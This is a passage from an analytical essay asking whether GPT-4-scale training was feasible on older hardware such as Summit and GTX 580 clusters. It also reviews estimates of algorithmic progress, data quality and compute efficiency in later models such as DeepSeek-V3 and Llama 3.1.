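Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks GPT-4 had to wait for the hardware of 2022. Pilz and colleagues describe it as the leading AI supercomputer of January 2019, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s, a power requirement of 13 MW and a cost of about $200 million in 2025 dollars. (They give its speed as 3.5e19 FLOP/s in a footnote, which must be a slip for 3.5e18, since they also say that Colossus, at 2.0e20, was over 50 times as fast.) For GPT-4, the calculation is:

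2.1e25 / (27,648 × 1.25e14 × 0.30) ≈ 20 million seconds, or about 234 days

Summit had nearly two thirds of the rated speed of those 3.5 million GTX 580s but used about a sixty-fifth of the power. Using Summit would avoid most of the practical difficulties of the 2012 calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations also suggest that V100s could handle runs of this size. The simulated V100 clusters keep most of their efficiency up to about 3e27 FLOP, more than 100 times GPT-4's compute.

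Researchers did train large models on Summit. *ProtTrans* (2020) reports training language models on protein sequences using 936 of Summit's nodes (six V100s each), about a fifth of the machine.

*RedPajama* (2024) describes problems with training a 7-billion-parameter language model on Summit with 1 trillion tokens of text. The team could use only 3,072 V100 GPUs, because the connections between nodes were slow and other projects needed the rest of the machine. Modern software had to be rebuilt to run on Summit's main processors. The V100 also lacks bf16, a 16-bit number format that makes training more stable, so the team had to lower the learning rate, which it thinks may have hurt the results.

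The team found that using more chips would have required batches larger than 4 million tokens, which would have made the model learn less well. GPT-4 may have avoided this problem, because its batches reportedly reached 60 million tokens. With the same number of tokens per chip, batches that large would have kept all of Summit's chips busy. The slow connections would still have been a problem, and GPT-4's training run was about 500 times as large as RedPajama's. A real attempt could easily have taken a year or more instead of eight months, but the chips it needed already existed.

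### The results together

The table lists the calculations by date. Those labelled "author's arithmetic" apply the formula at the start of the section to published hardware figures.

| Year | Machine | Model or run | Utilisation | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | 1e26 FLOP | 100% | $9 billion trillion | MIT FutureTech |
| 2005 | BlueGene/L | GPT-2, 1e21 FLOP | 76% | 41 days | Dynomight |
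| 2005 | BlueGene/L | GPT-2, 1e21 to 2.5e21 FLOP | 30% | 105 to 263 days | author's arithmetic |
| 2012 | 8 GTX 580s | Base transformer, 3.3e18 FLOP | 30% | 10 days | author's arithmetic |
| 2012 | 3.5 million GTX 580s | GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP | about 50% | 3 months, $1 billion for cards | rescaled from Epoch AI |
| 2012 | 16.8 million GTX 580s | 1e26 FLOP | about 50% | 3 months, $5 billion for cards | Epoch AI |
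| 2012 | Titans, cost spread over 7 years | 1e26 FLOP | 25% | $12 billion | MIT FutureTech |
| 2012 | 1,900 Titans | 1e26 FLOP | 25% | 3 months, $185 billion to buy | author's arithmetic |
| 2019 | Summit | GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP | 30% | 234 days | author's arithmetic |
| 2026 | Rented H100s | 1e26 FLOP | 40% | $105 million | MIT FutureTech |

### Who would have paid?

These calculations show that some machine could have done the arithmetic, but not that anyone would have paid for it. A 2012 version of GPT-4 would have needed well over a million times as many cards as AlexNet and at least $2 billion, all for an architecture that nobody had tested. MIT FutureTech thinks a government or one of the largest companies could have afforded the larger 1e26 run in 2012. That may be right, but neither had any reason to expect a useful result.

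The history of AI supercomputers suggests that a lack of reasons to spend held back training even when the machines existed. The largest ones of 2019, such as Summit, belonged mainly to governments and did scientific work. Pilz and colleagues think that successful commercial models, including GPT-3, then attracted investment, which paid for bigger machines and better models. Companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. They also estimate that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned machine was always about ten times as fast as the largest training run required. Companies also needed their machines for experiments and other work, but the size of the biggest available computer clearly did not determine the size of the biggest run.

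The objection about cost is much weaker for small models. A group needed only $2,400 worth of graphics cards to find out whether a transformer worked, so it didn't have to risk $2 billion. Good translations could then have helped it raise money for a somewhat larger model. This gradual route is more plausible than going straight to GPT-4, and it would have started to produce useful results before 2017.

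### Was there enough text?

One reader of Dynomight's essay doubted that there was enough text in 2005 to train GPT-2, which was trained on about 40 gigabytes from 8 million documents. The quantity seems manageable, since search engines already indexed billions of pages and 40 gigabytes would fit on one hard disk. Choosing good pages would have been harder, because OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and Reddit only started in 2005. Newspaper archives or books might have worked instead, though somebody would have had to collect them and get permission.

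GPT-4 trained on far more text than GPT-3, reportedly 13 trillion tokens including repeats. Much of the text for large models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to *RedPajama*, the archive holds crawls from 2013 onwards, and the 84 monthly crawls between 2014 and April 2023 gave 37 trillion tokens of reasonable-quality English, or 20.5 trillion without duplicates. The average crawl had about 440 billion tokens before duplicates were removed. One or two crawls would have been enough for GPT-3, but collecting enough for GPT-4 took years.

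The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much this would have mattered. Suppose that a laboratory in 2012 had the cards for 2e25 FLOP but only 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used. If it saw each token once, it would have to spend the compute on a model with about 11 trillion parameters:

loss ≈ 1.817 + 0.014 + 0.131 ≈ 1.96

The last term is the data penalty, which a larger model can't reduce. With enough text, a compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with about 9e23 FLOP, less than a twentieth as much compute. The formula is unreliable so far from the models used to fit it, and training on the text several times would reduce the penalty somewhat. Even so, most of those 3.5 million cards would have been wasted.

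MIT FutureTech regards text as another product of cheap hardware. People write online because they have computers and phones, and scanning printed books requires good character recognition, which improves with compute. This is a fair argument about the whole economy, but a rich laboratory in 2005 that could buy a faster computer still couldn't buy the text that other people would write over the next ten years. For GPT-4, text was therefore probably a separate limit until well after 2012. The supply of text doesn't explain the date of the first transformer, which was trained on collections of translated sentences.

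### Would cheaper computers have brought the ideas sooner?

MIT FutureTech argues that researchers would have found the missing ideas sooner with faster machines, partly because those machines would have encouraged methods that use a lot of compute. Rosenblatt was already discussing deep networks in 1962, and in 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman proposed training recurrent networks to predict the next word.

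The argument is convincing for Rosenblatt and probably for Elman, whose computers could run only tiny networks. It is weaker for the years just before the transformer. The processors Vaswani and colleagues used were only about six times as fast as a GTX 580. Britz and colleagues' much larger study of recurrent translation models used roughly 3e21 FLOP. By the same method of counting, even that would have taken 100 GTX 580s about seven months. The cards would have cost $30,000, which many companies and some universities could have afforded in 2012.

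Britz and colleagues were building on other work, and nobody in 2012 knew which experiments to run. Researchers first had to discover attention and several other methods, and they trained many networks in the process. Cheaper chips would probably have shortened that search by letting more people take part. But the hardware needed for each step was already fairly cheap, and most of the missing steps were ideas that nobody had thought of yet.

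### If people had known the result

Dynomight offers a thought experiment that separates knowing how to build a language model from knowing that one is possible. Civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 1e21 FLOP is enough to train a statistical model that generates useful text. They don't know about the transformer or the many smaller methods used to train it.

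Dynomight thinks they would still build one before reaching the computers of 2018, and compares their position to that of the United States in 1961. The engineers who planned the moon landing knew the physics, and their government knew it wanted the result, so it could commit a large budget to a distant goal. Nobody who worked on language models in 2000 could plan that way. Dynomight also argues that a successful demonstration helps competitors more than technical details do, because they learn from it that the investment will pay off. The surge of spending after GPT-3 fits this argument well.

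But the remembered sentence is true only for people who have the right method. If the fits by Gundlach and colleagues hold so far beyond their data, an LSTM would need over 1,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 1e21 FLOP, and training it on BlueGene/L would have taken centuries. People who tried the recurrent networks of 2005 would therefore have failed, and might have concluded that the sentence was false. The word "useful" is also too strong, because GPT-2 answered questions badly.

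But they would have had a strong reason to keep looking. A government that believed the sentence could have paid hundreds of researchers to try different architectures, starting with small ones that ran in a few days. The researchers who worked on language models in 2005 had computers just as fast, but they had no assurance that the search would produce anything useful.

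## How much algorithmic progress depended on growing compute

The calculations for older machines assumed that people already had the methods used to train GPT-2 and GPT-4. Without those methods, matching either model would have taken far more compute. Researchers call this reduction in compute algorithmic progress. A laboratory with small computers could have had most of it early if it came from a steady flow of ideas that work at any scale, but would have gained much less if it came from a few ideas whose benefit grew with the size of training runs.

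### The eight-month halving time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results on how well 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

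A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate at roughly threefold progress a year but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64 times, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho. The compute needed for a given level of performance would halve about every 21 months at the low end of that range and about every 2 months at the high end.

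To get these figures, Ho and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula for loss and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The formula predicts the loss from N_eff and D_eff. Since training compute is about 6ND, "effective compute" grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if physical compute stays fixed, and the halving time is ln 2 / (g_N + g_D). A halving time of 8.4 months means the two rates sum to about 0.99 a year, so effective compute grows about 2.7-fold each year.

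The researchers compared about 90 versions of this model. They fitted each one repeatedly, leaving out one result at a time, and checked how well it predicted the missing result.

The figure of 22,000 comes from extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023. Over nine years, small differences in the halving time compound into large differences in the total gain. A halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of 7,400, while 22,000 requires about 7.5 months. Ho and colleagues themselves call the extrapolation naive, and their dataset does not directly show a gain of even 10,000.

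They also found that compute mattered more than methods. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. They divided the credit for lower loss using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Better methods account for about 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM. They account for 19 per cent of the improvement from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and larger models and datasets account for the rest.

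### When compute and date rise together

The method assumes that progress depends on the date, not on the size of the training run. But later models also used more compute, so the fit can easily attribute gains from compute to the date.

Byrnes (2026) gives a simple example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, and that the transformer's advantage was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. The method would count this as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms between 2018 and 2025, or nearly 40 per cent a year, even though nobody had improved any algorithm since the switch.

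Ho and colleagues knew about this problem. They tried three versions in which the scaling exponents could vary, and these predicted the missing results almost as well as the preferred version. Whether methods improved steadily or became more useful with scale therefore can't be determined from the data. Their separate estimate for the transformer doesn't answer the question either, because they assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. That assumption makes the estimated gain nearly constant (6.6 times at 1e22 FLOP and 7.2 times at 1e25).

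The dataset is also biased by differences between laboratories. Some have better methods than others, and the ones that do may also have more compute, but the model treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the study of research compute and staff at AI companies, argues that this could distort the estimated rate of progress in either direction. According to Epoch AI, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

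### Taking the gain apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. Along with their scaling experiments on LSTMs and transformers, they took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. The gains were small:

- Normalising the signal before each block instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87.
- The AdamW rule for updating parameters gave 1.67 times over the older SGD.
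- Rotary embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its query and key, gave 1.44 times over the original transformer's method.
- SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17 times.
- Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

Multiplying the separate estimates for each component exaggerates the total gain. At these small scales, they imply a 21.7-fold gain from an LSTM to a modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. One likely reason is that designers choose components to work together, so a single old component does more harm in a modern network than it did in its original one.

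Adding allowances from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisation brings the small-scale total to about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues think that scale supplies most of it. They extended their fitted curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
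|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. The first two changes depend on scale and together make up 88 per cent. The remaining gain is a factor of 2.6. Most of it comes from mixture of experts, which contributes a factor of 2, an estimate taken from other studies. The other post-2017 changes contribute a factor of only about 1.3.

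The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, a modest gap given the uncertainty in both numbers. Modest changes in the LSTM's exponent move the total from a few hundred to tens of thousands, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers showed. If the exponent changes but the formula's constant stays fixed, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, though this also changes the formula's predictions for the losses that the researchers measured. The scale-dependent changes provide most of the gain in all these cases.

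Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla row with the constants DeepMind published, including the rounded β, rather than the corrected ones. At 1.3e22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. Under the corrected formula, a run that divided its compute well between parameters and tokens would need about 2.4 times less compute to match that model, rather than 3.7 times less. This would lower the total to about 2,200 but leave the scale-dependent share at 88 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

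Their results also change the usual comparison between algorithms and hardware. They estimate that for a training run of 1e16 FLOP, algorithmic progress since the LSTM may have improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20. If chip efficiency doubles every two years, it improves by a factor of 32 in ten years, so someone limited to runs of that size would have gained more from a decade of better chips than from all the new methods.

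### Measuring from a different starting point

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, keeping the design fixed while training compute grows at the historical rate.

Compared with an LSTM, each model is more efficient than the last, because the transformer's lead widens with compute. The measured gain grows by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with a dense transformer, every model has the same gain of 2, so the growth rate is 0 per cent. If the first model had a gain of 1,000 over an LSTM, the figures would be:

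| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,657 | 2 |
| 4 | 4,331 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The right-hand one would matter to an engineer choosing between this year's design and last year's, and it shows that the company has discovered nothing. The left-hand one shows how much compute people would have needed if the transformer had never existed, but it is a poor guide to how quickly researchers were producing new ideas.

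### Methods at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual methods on nanoGPT, a small public version of GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and recorded how many steps a method needed to match the baseline's final loss. If a method never matched it, they measured how much sooner the baseline had reached that method's best loss.

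Two of the methods change how attention works. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, and multi-query attention makes them share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. With sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
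| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Those three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings helped at both model sizes, so Sanderson and colleagues call them compute-independent. FlashAttention saved almost no FLOP, as expected, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query and sparse attention hurt the smaller model but did little harm to the larger one. A researcher who could train only the smaller model would have had good reason to drop both.

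A scale-invariant method should keep the same gain as models grow, but the combined gain of the three helpful methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, the methods would soon help very little. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 50,000 training steps were also only a twelfth of a full nanoGPT run, so the fall may partly reflect how quickly each model learns at the start.

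The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should be above 1, but it is given as 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, by a smaller margin. These experiments are reasonable evidence that small tests can undervalue a method, but the exact gains are unreliable.

### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, which is probably too low. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain over a dense transformer grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with a gain of 7 times at 1e22 FLOP in one and 20 times at only 1e20 FLOP in the other. An earlier comparison by Google researchers, which Sanderson and colleagues use, also found a speed-up of about 7 times.

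This makes intuitive sense because each expert sees only part of the training text, so a short run gives it little from which to learn a speciality. The overhead of choosing experts and moving data between them is also proportionally larger for a small model.

With a gain of 7 instead of 2, the total at 1.3e22 FLOP would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, closing most of the gap to Ho and colleagues' 22,000. About 97 per cent of the logarithmic gain would depend on scale. The imaginary company's progress against a dense transformer would no longer be zero, although it still would not have invented anything after the first year.

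### The core algorithm after 2018

Leaving aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm have cut training compute by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2 for tricks they left out. Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models and wrote the post quickly, so his estimate is an informed guess based on other people's measurements.

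He puts several important kinds of work in other categories. Some methods made long texts practical, and he doesn't know how to express their value as a saving in compute. Others, such as FlashAttention, keep processors busy, but utilisation can't go above 100 per cent, so they can't support exponential progress for long.

Byrnes uses this second point against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent because of slow links between the chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The company could call this recovery an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times. An outsider would see the same utilisation on a larger cluster and already have counted the improvement as extra compute.

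As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, which is about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

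He chose the factors to fit the total, so the example shows only that his account is possible. If the factors are about right, a dramatic fall in cost needed only a fivefold improvement in the algorithm.

### Better data

Data, the largest factor in Byrnes's sum after 2019, doesn't appear in the Gundlach table. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, computer code and exam-style questions. Companies now pay specialists to write such material, and Millidge puts the revenue of two of the biggest suppliers at around $1 billion each.

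Millidge admits that he is arguing mainly from experience. As a direct test, he proposed using the same amount of compute to train an old and a new design, each on both old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text dataset, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these with 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets.

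At 1e19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 times, or 1.51 times per year. Improvements in training recipes over six years gave a gain of 3.7 times, or 1.24 times per year.

Patel and Han conclude that improvements in data and in recipe are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But if the savings in compute were independent, they should multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is not much more than the gain from data alone. A laboratory that already had the best data therefore seems to have gained little at this scale from also using the best recipe.

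These results are good evidence that data mattered for small models, but there are two reasons not to extend them to GPT-4. First, filtering keeps only the best pages, which suits a small model that can't absorb much. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and if it has only the filtered pages, it must train on them many times. Forethought cites a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until training on all the data is best. Second, Patel and Han point out that much work on model design exists to keep big runs stable and make big clusters usable. Such work shows almost no gain at 1e19 FLOP, but without it a run of 2e25 FLOP might fail.

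The other reason is that Ho and colleagues, like Gundlach and colleagues, measured loss on ordinary text, whereas Millidge, Patel and Han are discussing how well models answer questions. Training on exam-style material can raise a test score a lot without helping a model predict a Wikipedia article. Data may therefore explain most of the recent progress on tests without explaining most of the factor of 22,000. Ho and colleagues did find that tokens became more useful faster than parameters did, but their method can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text.

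Some improvements in data also depend on compute that the usual figures leave out. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed about 3 per cent of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30 times leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Figures for synthetic text often leave out the compute used to train the model that generated it. A strong model has to be trained before it can be used to teach a weak one, so this kind of progress needed growing cumulative compute even though the final run was small.

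### Faster estimates from recent models

Studies of more recent models have produced much higher rates. Epoch AI lists a 2025 study led by Ho that estimated progress at a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across different families of models. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, got a median factor of 16 a year. His overall guess was 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

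| Estimate | What it measures | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss, all methods and data | about 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss, against an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Byrnes | core algorithm since 2018 | up to about 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | question answering at 1e19 FLOP, recipes and data together | 1.57 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | test scores | 6 times |
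| Scher, 2025 | test scores | 16 times |

The rows differ mainly in what they count. The last two include some gains from training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning, and cover years in which companies were buying a lot of specialised data. They also cover models trained with far more compute than Patel and Han used.

Scher picked a level of ability and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell, a method Ho also used in part. Few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores, so a single pair can greatly affect the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

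Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, including gains from later stages of training, but he finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improve that fast. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both help explain the gap, though he is not sure they fully account for it.

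### Progress with compute held fixed

Forethought estimated how much algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 depended on growing compute by comparing the gains from the same methods with and without growth in the size of training runs. With the actual growth in compute, the methods in the Gundlach study gave a 21,400-fold efficiency gain, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed for a given performance about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with a halving time of about 13 months.

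These figures come from the first version of the paper, which MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises. The current version uses new fits and stops at 2023, so its total of 3,360 isn't directly comparable with 21,400. But the fixed-compute figure hardly changes. The current fits give a gain of roughly 160 for a transformer trained with 1e18 FLOP.

The 13-month halving time is still misleading, because almost all of the gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and averaging that one change over eight years makes it look like a steady trend. A laboratory that already had the transformer in 2017 and stayed at 1e18 FLOP would have gained less than threefold from everything else in the table by 2023, or under 20 per cent a year. That is a little below the 24 per cent a year that Patel and Han measured for model recipes, and well below every headline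 estimate.

For a company in IBM's position in 2005, this means that only a few algorithmic ideas would have helped much. The transformer would have brought a large gain even in modest training runs. The many later refinements would have added little, and the Chinchilla correction almost nothing. Better text would have helped more, if anybody could have collected it.

Growing compute also made the transformer harder to miss. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered it by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then need 100 times less compute than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times less for a good one, and a researcher could hardly overlook a difference that large. This limits how late the transformer could have been discovered, but not how early.

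### If compute growth slows

If most past algorithmic progress depended on scale, many AI forecasts are wrong to assume that algorithms will keep improving by a fixed factor each year whatever happens to hardware. The fitted exponents imply that the same transformer's gain over an LSTM would grow by about 31 per cent a year if training compute only doubled annually, and would stop growing if compute did. A forecaster who had measured algorithmic progress against old models would see it fall sharply when chips became scarce.

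Discovery would probably slow down too, because small tests can undervalue methods that depend on scale and overvalue others. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Researchers without access to large runs would have trouble telling which methods were worth keeping.

However, the same evidence also makes past progress a weaker guide to future progress, which could be faster. Forethought suggests thinking of each level of compute as opening a new pool of possible methods. If training runs stopped growing at 1e27 FLOP, researchers could spend years exploring a pool they had barely touched, and nobody knows how much progress it would yield. The slow progress available at 1e18 FLOP is weak evidence about that. A method found later is also more useful as soon as it is found, because people can use it in larger runs.

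Progress in data may depend less on growing compute. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Researchers can also test some changes in data with little compute by training small models on different mixtures. But most of the public collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive, and discarding parts of a fixed stock can improve it only so many times.

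For a forecast of the next few years, the slower rate seems the safer starting point for pretraining, because there is fairly good evidence that progress there depends on scale, and the case that many methods remain untapped is mostly speculation. Reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which have produced many of the recent gains, are much harder to assess. Epoch AI cites training curves from Khatri and colleagues (2025) whose slope changes with better reinforcement learning methods, which suggests that the value of these methods depends on scale. But Forethought knows of no work that cleanly measures their compute-equivalent gain at different levels of training compute, as researchers have done for pretraining.

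## GPT-4-level models since 2023

At least one later model reached GPT-4's level with about a sixth of the compute, so 2e25 FLOP was not a true compute threshold for that level. Several developers have published enough detail since then to check this. It is less clear whether GPT-4 itself could have been trained with that little compute, because later developers had better data and could learn from earlier models.

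### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP of training compute, which matches Meta's reported figure and is about 1.8 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. It credits the improvement over its earlier models mainly to better data and a larger training run, since the architecture had barely changed.

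DeepSeek took the other route five months later. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

DeepSeek saved compute by using fewer parameters to process each token, 37 billion compared with a reported 280 billion for GPT-4. It did not train on less text than the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used for GPT-4.

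Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 11.1 times as many processor hours as DeepSeek-V3 and 11.5 times as many FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to Sanderson and colleagues, and DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Sanderson and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's compute-equivalent gain at about 11, but they warn that the two companies used different processors and that several changes in method contributed.

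At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, its official training run cost $5.6 million, and Meta's would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, which at other laboratories have cost far more than the final run.

The table compares the finished models on three sets of questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

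| Model | Training compute, FLOP | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | about 2e25 | 85.4 | 64.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 88.6 | 73.3 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3e24 | 86.0 | 66.4 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 88.5 | 75.9 | 59.1 |

Meta supplied the first three rows of scores and DeepSeek the last, so differences of a point or two may come from how each company ran the tests. The GPT-4 in the table is a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, whose compute Epoch AI could estimate only from its scores. For the original model, OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent on MMLU and 67 per cent on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1 and 65.2 per cent before any training to follow instructions. It was about as good as the original GPT-4 on these tests and was trained with less than a sixth of the estimated compute.

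Much older machines could have handled a run of that size. At one-third utilisation, the 10,000 V100s that Microsoft assembled for OpenAI by 2020 could have done 3.3e24 FLOP in about three months. In practice, the run would have taken longer, because V100s can't do the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used and a mixture of experts sends a lot of data between servers. Even so, OpenAI probably had enough hardware for a model of this quality almost three years before it released GPT-4, but it lacked DeepSeek's methods and, very likely, its training text.

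### Smaller models at the same level

A model trained with less compute than DeepSeek-V3 has probably matched GPT-4 on MMLU, a well-known test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU. OpenAI reported a score of about 85 per cent with the model reasoning at length before each answer. That is close to GPT-4's score, and gpt-oss-20b used roughly a sixty-fifth of GPT-4's training compute.

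A single test can overstate a small model's ability, since the model may do well on exam questions and still answer fewer factual questions correctly than a larger one. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on exams but did worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions in English.

Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) uses a broader measure, an index that averages ten benchmarks. In his fitted trend, the least training compute needed to score 20 on the index fell by a factor of 8.6 a year from March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, to July 2025. This is a total reduction by a factor of about 150, to around 1.4e23 FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's training compute.

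Commenters on the post gave several reasons to think such figures are too high. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time. Some of the index's scores for older models are also estimates rather than test results, which affects the start of this trend line. Scher repeated his analysis using only models released since July 2024, most of which had actual test results, and the typical rate hardly changed. The factor of 150 is still rough, but the compute needed to match GPT-4's scores clearly fell substantially in little more than two years.

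### Learning from larger models

Someone who believes in a threshold can accept all of this and still argue that the first GPT-4-level model had to use a lot of compute. In distillation, a small model trains on answers written by a large one, and the usual figure for the small model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI explains that if nobody has trained a model with more than 1e25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best existing model with less compute, but it can't turn another 1e25 FLOP into a model that is better than any of its teachers.

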